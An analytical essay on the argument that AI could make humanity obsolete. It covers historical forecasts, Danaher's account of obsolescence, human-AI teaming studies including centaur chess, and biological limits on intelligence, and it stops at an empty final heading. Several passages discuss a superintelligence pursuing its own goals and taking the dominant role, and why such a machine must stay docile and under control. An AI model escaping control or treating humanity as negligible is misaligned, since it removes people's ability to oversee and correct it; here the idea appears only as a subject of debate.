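# Could AI make humanity obsolete? Limits on human intelligence and what obsolescence would mean for a species

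## What is the argument that AI could make humanity obsolete?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do things that people use intelligence to do. Since the nineteenth century, some writers have argued that such machines could make humanity obsolete. Their argument is roughly that human intelligence has an upper limit, that machines will pass it, and that no person or group, however well trained, will then have anything useful to add to what machines can do alone.

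The argument that AI could make humanity obsolete is about the whole species, so it goes further than the familiar forecast that AI will take some jobs. When the word processor put typists out of work, they could learn to do something else because plenty of other work still needed a person. The obsolescence argument is that no such work would remain.

The argument also differs from the warning that AI will kill everyone. Employers can manage without retired people, but that doesn't put most of them in danger, and an engineered plague could wipe out humanity while human labour was still in great demand. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, lists the obsolescence argument separately from arguments about extinction and finds six speakers making it. In outline, the argument is that AI will reach or exceed the human level across broad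 domains, people will stop contributing anything unique or necessary, and AI will take over the dominant role on Earth.

### Human level and beyond

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task rather than just one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom includes common sense and the ability to plan (*Superintelligence*, 2014). The program AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it does not have general intelligence.

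Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI about as capable as a typical person at most mental tasks. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the threshold at the median human in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. They add that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks, because existing models already are.

Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in virtually every field. Definitions differ on how capable it has to be. Bostrom (2009), in the short essay *Superintelligence* (not the later book of the same title), compares it with the best individual human brains. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, requires a gap at least as wide as the one between the cleverest human and a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require it to outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single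 problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A machine could meet Bostrom's standard but not this one, because a research field or a large company can do things that none of its members could do alone.

### From Butler to Bostrom

In June 1863, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius" by Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. The letter treats machines as a new kingdom of life and asks what sort of creature will succeed man as ruler of the earth. Butler answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors", and that man will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. In his account, the machines treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and, above all, build more of them, at least until machines can reproduce on their own.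 The letter, which is at least half a joke, ends by calling for the destruction of every machine on earth.

Computers made the idea more concrete. In 1951, Alan Turing warned that a machine might come to think more intelligently than we do (quoted in Wilks, 2019). Even if people could still switch it off, he wrote, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked in Turing's wartime code-breaking team, was more hopeful and more specific. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) wrote that the survival of man depended on building such a machine early.

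In a passage that Bostrom and many others quote, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any man, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, in which AI systems build better AI systems at a rising pace. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", which would make humans obsolete, but only as inventors. Good added the condition that the machine must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, which Chalmers omits when quoting the passage.

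Hans Moravec (1993), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast in *The Age of Robots* that four generations of general-purpose robot would appear between 2000 and 2040, the first with the brainpower of a reptile and the last with that of a human. He expected cheap robots to displace labour so widely that the working day would have to shrink to almost nothing for everyone to stay usefully employed. He did not mind this prospect, and expected voters to tax the robot industries and pay themselves pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age towards birth. The result would be "the long, comfortable retirement of the entire original-model human race".

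A gloomier paper from the same year, *The Coming Technological Singularity* by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years and the end of the human era shortly after. Vinge thought Good had missed the most disturbing part, which was that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. Before then, Vinge expected automation to take over higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a shrinking elite. Vinge considered humanity's physical extinction one possible outcome, and perhaps not the most frightening.

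Bostrom turned these scattered speculations into a book-length case in 2014, arguing that AI progress may not even slow down at human level. The 2009 essay gives the reasons. Artificial neurons can run a million times faster than biological ones, machines may have better designs and better ways of learning, and a copy of a machine starts with everything its predecessors learned.

### A recent statement

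In *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025) conclude that if AI displaces humanity, it will probably do so through "gradual obsolescence rather than direct destruction". The two authors, who teach at management and business schools in Tunis, do not go as far as the more alarming books on the subject. They regard the idea that a superhuman AI would kill everyone as speculative and point out that no system of the time had shown it could improve itself unaided.

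They worry that an intelligence far enough above ours would be indifferent to us. It would pursue its own goals and treat humanity as negligible, with no more reason to fight us than we have to make war on ants. By their estimate, people could still compete with a machine with an IQ of 200. But they equate an IQ of 1000 with a million times the human capacity for solving problems, at which point people would supply 0.0001% of total problem-solving capacity and become "computationally irrelevant".

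The paper takes a good deal for granted. It assumes that machine ability is growing exponentially and will go on doing so. It relies on Gabor's Law, a maxim that whatever is technologically possible ends up being done, to conclude that neither ethics nor warnings will deflect the race to build AGI, although an earlier page calls technical progress "a regulated construction". It also treats IQ as a scale that runs upward without end. An IQ score places a person relative to other people, and the authors state the conversion from 1000 points to a millionfold advantage without deriving it. (They do concede that IQ leaves out much of what intelligence is.)

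The last step of the argument also has a gap. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane go from people supplying a tiny share of all problem-solving to people being replaced, but say little about what the machines would cost to run or what anyone might still want from a human being. They also say they do not know how the replacement would happen.

### Six premises

Chalmers recommends writing arguments of this kind as numbered premises, because a critic then has to choose which one to deny and accept the cost of denying it. Chalmers's own version has three. There will be human-level AI, people or machines will soon extend it beyond the most intelligent human, and a further round of improvement will soon amplify the result into superintelligence. That gets as far as the existence of a very clever machine. To get from there to an obsolete humanity takes several more steps, and the whole argument comes to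 six premises:

1. Limit: human ability has an upper bound, which schooling, tools and teamwork do not remove.
2. Machine: AI can go well past that bound.
3. Breadth: AI can do this at nearly all useful work, and not only at a few specialities.
4. Cost: AI can do the work cheaply enough that it displaces people.
5. Demand: nothing that anyone wants has to come from a human being.
6. Consequence: people who are no longer needed lose their income, their power or their lives.

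The argument needs the limit premise because people whose abilities could grow indefinitely might keep pace with the machines. Premises 1 to 5 together imply obsolescence, and the consequence premise adds that this would be a disaster. A writer can accept some of these premises and reject others. Moravec expected machines to take over nearly all productive work but expected people to live well anyway, which amounts to rejecting the consequence premise. Butler expected machines to become supreme but thought people would still feed, repair and build them, so he did not claim full breadth. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane rest their argument almost entirely on the machine premise.

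### Two routes to the conclusion

One version of the argument, which readers associate with Bostrom, assumes an AI far more intelligent than us, with its own aims. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans dominate the planet because of their brains. According to the Oxford Martin School's summary of *Superintelligence* (2014), the fate of our species would come to depend on what a machine superintelligence did, just as the fate of the gorillas now depends more on us than on the gorillas.

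Here the machine premise has to hold in a strong form. The system must excel at whatever confers power, such as inventing, planning and persuading, all of which Bostrom lists among the things a superintelligence would do extremely well. It does not need every human skill, and being bad at hairdressing would not make it less dangerous. Cost and demand hardly matter. Gorillas did not lose ground to humans through price competition, and they do not control the forest even though tourists pay to see them. Whether people then come to harm, or even survive, depends on the machine's goals, since a superintelligence whose goals matched ours could leave us idle and safe. This is why Good's condition about docility matters so much on this route.

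The economic route does not require exceptionally intelligent machines. Suppose machines only ever match an ordinary competent worker, but do so at nearly everything, and running one costs less than feeding a person. An employer then has little reason to hire the person, whether or not human intelligence has a ceiling. This argument replaces the limit and machine premises with the modest claim that AI can match people, and depends more on breadth, cost and demand. The economist Wassily Leontief gave the classic comparison in 1983, in a passage reproduced in Fabius Maximus' *Lessons for us about AI from the horse apocalypse* (2017). Tractors first reduced and then eliminated the role of horses in farming, and Leontief expected the role of people as the most important factor of production to diminish in the same way. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues more recently that if AI can do virtually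 any mental task, people may have nothing left to offer that is worth a living wage.

Bostrom's book also describes this route, so the two views are compatible. *Superintelligence 17*, a guide for an online reading group, summarises the book's section "Of horses and men". According to the guide, if cheap substitutes for human workers arrive quickly under light regulation, wages fall to about the price of the substitute, and the owners of capital take all the income.

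Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They expect machine thinking to become cheap and abundant to some degree even if the best models make no further breakthroughs. But they allow that many mental tasks may still require people, and the economic argument for obsolescence depends on AI being able to do a wide range of tasks.

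What happens to people at the end of this route depends on who owns the machines and who can vote. Moravec assumed that robots would never get the vote, and that people would use this advantage, one of the few they had left, to protect their pensions. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario without that safeguard. Robots join the workforce as legal persons in 2030 and soon overtake people at almost all the remaining work. People become a minority of consumers and voters, and only a tiny fraction of them still matter economically, as owners of robots.

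One route can also lead to another. Cheap machines of human ability could do AI research in great numbers, start the loop that Good described and produce the superior intellect that Bostrom fears. But a superintelligence might come first. If it cost more to run than the staff of a large company, it could threaten people's control over their future while most of them still had jobs.

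## What would it mean for a species to be obsolete?

Both routes end with humanity obsolete, a word people use more often for machines than for living things. In *Technological Change and Human Obsolescence*, John Danaher, a philosopher at NUI Galway in Ireland, works out what the word means when applied to people. He defines obsolescence as the state of no longer being useful or used. Usefulness depends on what somebody wants a thing for, so nobody can tell whether a thing is obsolete by examining it alone. A thirty-year-old computer may still run its word processor perfectly well, but it is obsolete because its owner now wants to connect to the internet and run current software, which newer machines can do.

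With people, the mismatch is between what a person can do and the standards their society sets. Danaher's main example is the human computers, people who did arithmetic in their heads or on paper for scientific and military research. They were as good at arithmetic as ever when they lost their jobs, but digital machines had raised the expected performance beyond what a person could match. After that, nobody had much reason to train new human computers.

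### How people become obsolete

Danaher describes three ways a person can become obsolete. Their abilities can decline through illness, accident or old age. Society's standards can change while their abilities stay the same, as when the Church loses influence and demand for a Catholic priest's services falls. Or rivals can improve, as happened to the human computers. These can combine, since better rivals also raise customers' expectations. The argument about AI relies mainly on rivals improving, and would work even if people's abilities never declined.

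Cases also vary along two dimensions. Obsolescence is actual if the person's abilities really do fall short, and perceived if the person or other people only believe that they do. It is narrow if it covers a few activities, and general if it covers a broad range of them, conceivably all. Danaher's verdicts on the four combinations are as follows:

| | Actual | Perceived |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | Has happened: the human computers | Has happened: employers wrongly assume that an older worker cannot do a certain job |
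| **General** | Uncertain: a person's abilities meet no standard at all | Plausible: a society wrongly assumes that its old people have nothing to contribute |

### Can anyone be obsolete at everything?

Danaher doubts only one combination, actual and general obsolescence, which is the one the argument about AI depends on. He gives two reasons. First, people do not serve a fixed list of purposes. They keep finding new activities and new reasons for doing them, so machines never take over all of them. Second, people value some activities for their own sake, such as friendship, family life and chess between humans, which is still popular although machines play better.

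The first reason proves less than it seems to, because an endless supply of new purposes keeps people useful only if machines are slower than people at learning to serve each new one. There are infinitely many multiplication problems, for example, and a computer is better than people at practically all of them.

Danaher's second reason is stronger, but it concerns a different kind of worth. A father who plays cards with his daughter is not trying to produce card games efficiently, so a machine that could play more games per hour would not make him obsolete. Activities like this give people something worthwhile to do, but they don't show that a laboratory or a hospital would still have a use for people. The second reason therefore counts against the demand premise (that nothing anyone wants has to come from a human being) but not against the breadth premise.

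Danaher calls general obsolescence uncertain rather than impossible, for three reasons. First, some people do lose every capacity, such as patients in a persistent vegetative state, although this is rare and technology is not usually the cause. Second, people may be able to find new purposes in principle but not in practice. A society devoted to the work ethic might fail to adapt to rapid automation, and would then treat some of its members as effectively useless. Marxist writers call such people "surplus populations", meaning people whom capitalist production does not need. Third, people can lose out to other people even in games and hobbies. Somebody who enjoys sudoku may enjoy it less when the neighbours are much faster.

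### From one person to the whole species

According to Danaher, how badly obsolescence hurts someone depends on how fast the change comes, whether they can retrain, and whether society can find another outlet for their abilities. A displaced typist can retrain or move to a town with more vacancies, and if neither works, the typist's children can train as nurses. None of these remedies would help a species that had no useful skills left.

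Conversely, every individual can become obsolete without the species becoming obsolete. Danaher discusses a scenario from the philosopher Robert Sparrow in which human enhancement technology improves so quickly that each group of enhanced people falls behind the next within a few years. Humanity would still be useful, because the newest people would be doing the work.

Adding up each person's contribution would also be the wrong way to measure humanity's. Suppose a ship carries two navigators, either of whom could bring it home. The ship would still reach port if one were absent, so each navigator's marginal contribution (how much better the result is with that person than without) is zero, even though the ship would be lost if both were absent. Likewise, the marginal contribution of every person on Earth could be zero even if humanity as a whole contributed something.

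A claim that a species is obsolete must therefore cover groups as well as individuals, and what they could learn as well as what they can do now.

### Machines with people and machines without them

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues briefly consider a test for this. Let an AI system work alone, then let it work together with a large group of people. If the two arrangements perform virtually identically, the people are obsolete. Writing M for the machines, H for the humans and V for how good the result is, the condition is:

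V(M + H) ≈ V(M)

The gap between the two sides is the people's marginal contribution. The formula does not include V(H), what people could achieve without the machines, so people can perform worse than a machine without being obsolete. Suppose an AI gets 90 diagnoses out of 100 right and a doctor gets 80. If the doctor is right about six of the ten patients whom the AI misdiagnoses, and the two can work out who is right whenever they disagree, then together they can reach 96. If the doctor is wrong about all ten of those patients, the doctor adds no correct diagnoses to the AI's 90.

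Genewein and colleagues had trouble defining superintelligence by comparison with human performance because people can do more with better technology. At the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Their preferred definition therefore compares the machine with experts who have only the technology of 2010. They decided against the "human obsolescence" definition partly because it is harder to meet, and potentially much harder if people can use AI to raise their own abilities far above today's level. They also thought it encouraged a common oversight, which is to forget that even if people could no longer add any mental work, they would still be needed to use the system to produce things that people find worthwhile. This would leave humans "far from obsolescence".

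The high bar is a reason not to define superintelligence this way, but it is not a flaw in a test of obsolescence, because people who can still improve the result with AI tools are still useful. The point about using the system is harder to settle. A diner who orders gets a better dinner than one who lets the cook guess, but does none of the cooking. If V measures how well the result suits people, then telling the machine what they want is a contribution. That contribution would shrink if machines became good at predicting what people want, and even before then it might occupy only a few people.

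The test also leaves out cost. People who add nothing to the best result machines can achieve might still find work if machines were scarce or expensive.

### Chess teams

Chess players have been trying something like this test since the late 1990s. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The following year Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player consults a chess program during play. Between 2005 and 2008 there were eight online "freestyle" tournaments, open to people, programs and teams of both, which players call centaurs. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) reports that centaurs consistently took first place, so people still improved the result even though programs alone could already beat the best human players.

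They did not have to be great chess players to do so. Two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, reports Kasparov's view that skill in managing several engines could make up for being weaker at chess.

The advantage of freestyle entries over engines alone depended on the measure. Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, later analysed the games with the engine Stockfish 4 in *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*. He ranked 850 freestyle performances together with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. Freestyle entries took 85 of the top 100 places when ranked by how often their moves matched Stockfish's choice, but slightly fewer than half when ranked by the average size of their errors. Agreement with a later and stronger engine is only indirect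 evidence of good play, so Regan's figures suggest that the human partners helped but don't show how much.

Shoresh and Loewenstein studied how the performance of such a team changes as the engine improves. They replaced the human with Maia, a program that imitates a player a little below master strength, and paired it with Leela, an engine that learned by playing against itself. When the two disagreed about a move, a third program, the manager, chose between them. A win against the opposing engine counted as 1 and a draw as 0.5. In the first experiment the partners were about equally strong, with Maia averaging 0.40 alone and Leela 0.35. With a strong chess engine as manager, the team reached at most 0.50. It reached 0.54 with a manager that had not been taught chess but had learned from experience which partner to rely on in which positions. Shoresh and Loewenstein suggest that the strong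 engine did worse because it picked moves that it could have followed up but its weaker teammates could not.

They then kept Maia the same and paired it with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. At the first step up, both managers still got better results from the team than Leela got alone, but at the next two steps neither did. An "oracle", a manager that could look ahead at how the opponent would actually reply, still found a few moves on which taking Maia's advice made a large difference. So Maia's advice was still sometimes useful, but no realistic manager could tell when to take it. The oracle's success is weaker evidence that humans would remain useful than it looks, though, because a manager with that much foresight would benefit from almost any second opinion.

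Results in real tournaments were similar. In a large freestyle event in 2017, an engine finished first and the best centaur came third. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, winning has become extremely difficult. Jon Edwards won the 32nd world championship, which ended in 2022. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he writes that he is as worried about what his experience predicts for other fields as he is excited about winning. Ten players shared the next championship. One contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 126 draws and no wins in that final.

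A chess final full of draws suggests that the human players no longer make a difference, but it could also mean that there is no room left to improve the play. If good engines almost never lose, no partner, human or machine, can improve on them. Many other kinds of work have no such limit. A medical research team can always look for a better drug, so a partner with a new idea could still help.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* draws a more hopeful lesson from the history of centaurs, which is that the human contribution can move instead of disappearing. People went from supplying strategic judgement to choosing and supervising engines, as one would expect if people are adaptable in the way Danaher describes. People would be obsolete at chess analysis only if engines found better moves and were also at least as good as people at every supporting job a person could switch to.

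### Teams outside chess

Researchers who study how people work with AI distinguish augmentation, in which a person does better with AI than without it, from synergy, in which the two together do better than either alone. Augmentation is not evidence against obsolescence, because a person who gets a lot of help from AI may still add nothing to what the AI could do alone.

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the teams did better than people alone but significantly worse than the better of the two partners alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from a task that called for a judgement. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the team 69%. The people were not very good at deciding when to trust the AI rather than themselves.

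Results varied considerably around the average. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that teams performed worse on tasks that involved making decisions but better on tasks that involved creating content. Teams usually outperformed both partners when the person was stronger, but usually fell short of the AI when the AI was stronger. The second pattern is more worrying for people because AI keeps improving. The experiments from 2022 and 2023, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

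Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers and expressed them in standard deviations so that different tests could be compared. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 in the 2024 analysis. Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in 2024.

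These figures do not show that people are already obsolete, partly because synergy is a stricter standard than the test above. Suppose a person scores 80, an AI scores 60 and the two together score 75. The team does worse than the person alone, so there is no synergy, but the person still adds 15 points to what the AI could do alone.

In other cases the person makes the machine's result worse. The manager can correct this fault in how the team works by letting the AI work alone, so with sensible management people's contribution can fall to zero but no lower. Obsolescence would mean that no way of organising the work raises that contribution above zero. An average over many experiments cannot establish this, because some of the teams were badly designed. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the people and the AI handled separate parts of a task, although they call this part of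 their analysis exploratory. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to test outdated models.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found that people and AI scored higher together than either did alone. In the study, 667 people answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered some questions alone and then others in conversation with one of two language models. People alone got 55.5% right. GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people working with it did better still. Llama-3.1-8B scored only 39% alone, but working with it still raised people's results by about 16 percentage points.

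People in the study also improved on questions that the AI could not solve alone, so they were doing more than copying its answers. Conversation seems to have mattered. When Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to an older set of experiments, in which the AI gave advice but people could not reply, the teams did worse than people alone on every question that the AI got wrong.

They also found that working well with AI is partly a separate skill from solving problems. People who were better at inferring what the AI knew got more out of it, but were no better than others when working alone. This resembles the chess amateurs' skill at managing engines, and is a reason to think people can still contribute after AI surpasses them, at least for a while. But both models in the study date from 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. As in chess, a person can add very little to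 the work of a model that gets nearly every question right.

### Obsolete for whom?

In all these experiments, someone had decided in advance what counted as a good result, such as a won game or a correct answer. The claim that humanity is obsolete has no such standard. Danaher points out that economic, political, social and personal forces all set standards for people, and the same person can fail one and meet another. Someone no employer wants to hire may be indispensable to an elderly parent.

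The economic route to obsolescence depends on whether people are useful to employers and customers, while the route associated with Bostrom ultimately depends on whether they are useful to the machine. Butler's machines treated people well because they still needed them for repairs. People could become useless to a superintelligence while remaining very useful to each other, or the other way round.

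The idea that humanity could be obsolete for its own purposes is harder to make sense of, because people not only do the work but are also the ones it is done for. A hospital could make its doctors and nurses obsolete by replacing them all with machines, but without patients it would have no reason to exist.

Strictly speaking, a species cannot be both obsolete and extinct because, as Danaher notes, someone must still exist to count as obsolete. Hunters helped wipe out the passenger pigeon while there was still a market for its meat, so it went extinct without becoming obsolete. The telegraph and radio made the homing pigeon nearly obsolete as a messenger, but people still breed it for racing.

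## Does the human brain set an upper limit on intelligence?

The first of the six premises is that human ability has an upper limit. That limit could be soft, meaning that more time, better tools, teamwork or changes to the body could raise it, or hard, meaning that none of these could. Biologists and psychologists have proposed several limits on what a brain can do, and most look soft, although some would be very difficult to raise.

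### Energy, heat and birth

An adult's brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Researchers measure this by multiplying blood flow through the brain by the difference in glucose between the blood entering and leaving it. They can also estimate it with a PET scanner, which tracks a radioactive form of glucose, as *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* describes. An adult's brain uses about 20 watts, according to Wang's *How does the brain do more with less energy?* (2026). A newborn's brain uses a far larger share of the body's energy, 65% according to Douglas Fox's 2011 Scientific American article *The Limits of Intelligence* and 87% according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

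Food probably once limited brain size. Great apes have 20 to 40 billion neurons and spend up to eight hours a day foraging. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, a later version of Fox's article, that our ancestors could support 86 billion neurons only because they learned to cook, which gets more calories from the same food. Today, a brain that used another 20 watts would need about 410 more kilocalories a day, less than a large bar of chocolate provides. According to *The restless brain*, a mental task often raises the brain's energy use by less than 5%, so a shortage of energy is unlikely to stop someone from solving a harder problem.

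Heat and childbirth don't seem to be the main obstacles either. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and a bigger heart could pump more blood. *Evolution of the human brain* (Hofman, 2014) cites a theoretical analysis in which heat and energy supply would not limit the brain until it was at least ten times its present size. A baby's head has to fit through a pelvis that also suits upright walking, but Hofman points out that more of the brain's growth can happen after birth. Surgeons can also deliver a baby by caesarean section.

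### Wiring a bigger brain

Hofman, who works at the Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience, thinks wiring is the real limit. If every unit in a network sends a connection to every other, U units need U(U − 1) connections. Ten units need 90, and a hundred need 9,900. A large brain can't support this many connections, so as brains grow, each neuron connects directly to a smaller share of the others. Even so, wiring takes up a growing share of the space. White matter, the bundles of long fibres that link distant regions, fills 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human's. By Hofman's estimate, it would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre primate brain, which is roughly twice the volume of ours.

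Signals also take longer to cross a bigger brain. In *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus*, researchers stimulated points on patients' brains during surgery and timed the responses elsewhere. Plotting delay against distance gave a speed of about 13 metres per second, but this figure is rough because distance accounted for less than 5% of the variation in delay.

Thicker fibres carry signals faster, but Scientific American reports that doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and adds only about 40% to its speed. Thinner fibres would save space but are more prone to noise. Neurons signal by opening ion channels, protein valves that heat can also open at random. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at the University of Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that in fibres about 150 to 200 nanometres wide, one stray opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest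 fibres in the brain are already close to that size. This is the closest thing to a hard limit on neurons, but it applies to the size of their fibres and doesn't directly limit how well a brain can think.

Hofman estimated how large a brain could usefully become by extending the trends across living monkeys, apes and humans to hypothetical larger primates. In this projection, the regions outside the neocortex reach their greatest volume when the brain is about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the size of our own. Beyond that, they shrink as the neocortex and its wiring take up more of the brain, and at about 8,750 cubic centimetres they disappear. Hofman takes 3,500 cubic centimetres as the point where processing capacity peaks. But that conclusion assumes that the volume of certain regions indicates how well the whole brain works, and nobody can test it on a real brain of that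 size.

Using a 1995 model that Hofman also cites, Peter Cochrane and colleagues estimated that the best brain size is about twice ours and that our brains process 20 to 30% less than the optimum. The ideal brain would therefore process only 25 to 43% more than ours, despite being twice the size. Both models assume that the brain's basic design stays the same. Laughlin doubts that there is a hard limit comparable to the speed of light, and expects each further increase in the resources devoted to the brain to bring a smaller gain.

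Brain size may not be the right thing to measure. The human braincase tripled in volume over about three million years, from roughly 450 to 1,350 millilitres. But according to *Messing with the mind*, human bodies also grew over that period, so the larger brain may not explain our unusual abilities.

### Four things at once

Working memory is the information a person can keep in mind and use at one moment. In *The Magical Number 4 in Short-Term Memory* (2001), the psychologist Nelson Cowan reviewed decades of experiments and concluded that adults can hold only about four items in working memory if they have no chance to rehearse or group them. In a typical experiment, people glance at a set of coloured squares and then say whether one has changed. They do well with three or four squares and get worse as the number rises.

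But an item can contain a great deal. Anders Ericsson, William Chase and Steve Faloon (1980) reported on a student who practised recalling strings of digits for more than 200 hours and went from 7 digits to 79. The student, a keen runner, remembered groups of digits as race times. When the experimenters switched to letters, the student's score fell back to about 6. The student had learned to pack more into each item, but the store itself had not grown. Mathematicians do something similar when they let one symbol stand for a long calculation, and anybody with a pencil can write down an intermediate result instead of remembering it.

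### Ten bits per second

A more recent argument for a limit concerns the speed of deliberate thought. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people perceive, decide and act at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An expert typist manages 120 words a minute, or two a second, and each word has about five characters. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the calculation is:

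2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

The fingers do not seem to be what slows people down. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One champion studied the cube for 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second while hardly moving. Zheng and Meister collected figures for many other activities:

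| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Playing Tetris at a high rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

By comparison, the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second.

The figure depends on what is counted. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites estimates for speech of about 39 bits per second when researchers count sounds and about 13 when they count words. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, objected in The New York Times (2024) that Zheng and Meister had left out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. But he found their argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks.

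The rate also varies with effort. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* found that people's processing rate rose as the task got harder. An easy task may therefore measure people's effort rather than their maximum rate. This objection is weaker for world records, since the competitors were presumably trying as hard as they could.

Even a firm limit of 10 bits per second would be weak evidence of how intelligent people can be, because it measures how fast they make choices, not how good those choices are. A grandmaster and a beginner who each make one chess move a minute produce information at much the same rate.

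The limit matters more for learning. Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who took in information at this speed day and night for a hundred years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. Their upper bound for the storage capacity of the brain's connections, which is deliberately generous, is 50 terabytes, more than ten thousand times as much. People therefore run out of time to learn long before their brains run out of storage, and no one can master more than a small part of what humanity knows.

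### Did evolution stop at us?

The writer James Miles argues in *We're as Smart as the Universe Gets* that intelligence has reached a ceiling because evolution has no further way to increase it.

According to Miles, intelligence in other animals stays low because clever animals are better at cheating one another, and only small groups can keep cheating under control. Chimpanzees, for example, rarely live in groups of more than a hundred. Humans overcame this limit when their brains became complex enough for language and shared ideas, which could hold thousands of unrelated people together. Culture rather than genes then determined how groups formed and behaved, so natural selection stopped making people cleverer. Miles concludes that no species anywhere can naturally become more intelligent than ours, and expects intelligent aliens to have an average IQ of around 100.

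Culture does not stop natural selection, though, which needs only inherited differences that affect how many children people have. In several dairying regions, people evolved the ability to digest milk as adults within the last ten thousand years, long after language arose. Augustine Kong and colleagues (2017) found that Icelanders with more of the gene variants associated with longer schooling tended to have fewer children. This finding counts against Miles's reason for thinking that evolution has stopped raising intelligence, but it fits the prediction that people will not evolve to be cleverer any time soon.

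Even if evolution had stopped, something smarter could still be possible. A trait stops improving when improvement no longer leads to more surviving offspring, and that can happen well short of what physics allows. Cheetahs evolved to run at about 100 kilometres an hour, but people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound. *link the limits of intelligence*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, notes that Fox's argument covers only how clever an animal could evolve to be, not how clever people could make themselves or a machine built from other materials. Miles also limits the claim to natural intelligence and discusses AI separately.

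In his 2014 book, Bostrom draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same event. If civilisation began as soon as a species was clever enough to start one, then humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have done it. On this view, the arrival of culture marks the minimum intelligence needed for civilisation and gives no evidence of an upper limit. I find no step in Miles's argument that rules this out.

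### Differences between people and between generations

Living people show that the average brain is well below the best that neurons can do. Test designers set the average IQ at 100 and the standard deviation at 15, so about one person in 44 scores above 130. Their brains use the same kind of neurons as everyone else's. Scientific American describes a 2009 brain-scanning study in which people with more direct connections between brain regions tended to have higher IQs, although this correlation doesn't show that the wiring caused the difference.

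Average IQ scores can also change quickly. During the twentieth century they rose by roughly three points a decade in many countries, a trend known as the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. Genes could not have changed that fast, so the likely causes include schooling, nutrition and health. Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg (2018) found that the trend later reversed in Norway, where the scores of men called up for military service rose until those born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so differences between families could not explain it.

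The Flynn effect is evidence that the limit on measured ability is partly soft. It is weaker evidence that people became more intelligent in general, because scores rose more on some kinds of tests than others. The effect's later reversal suggests that the gains may not continue on their own.

### Embryo selection and brain implants

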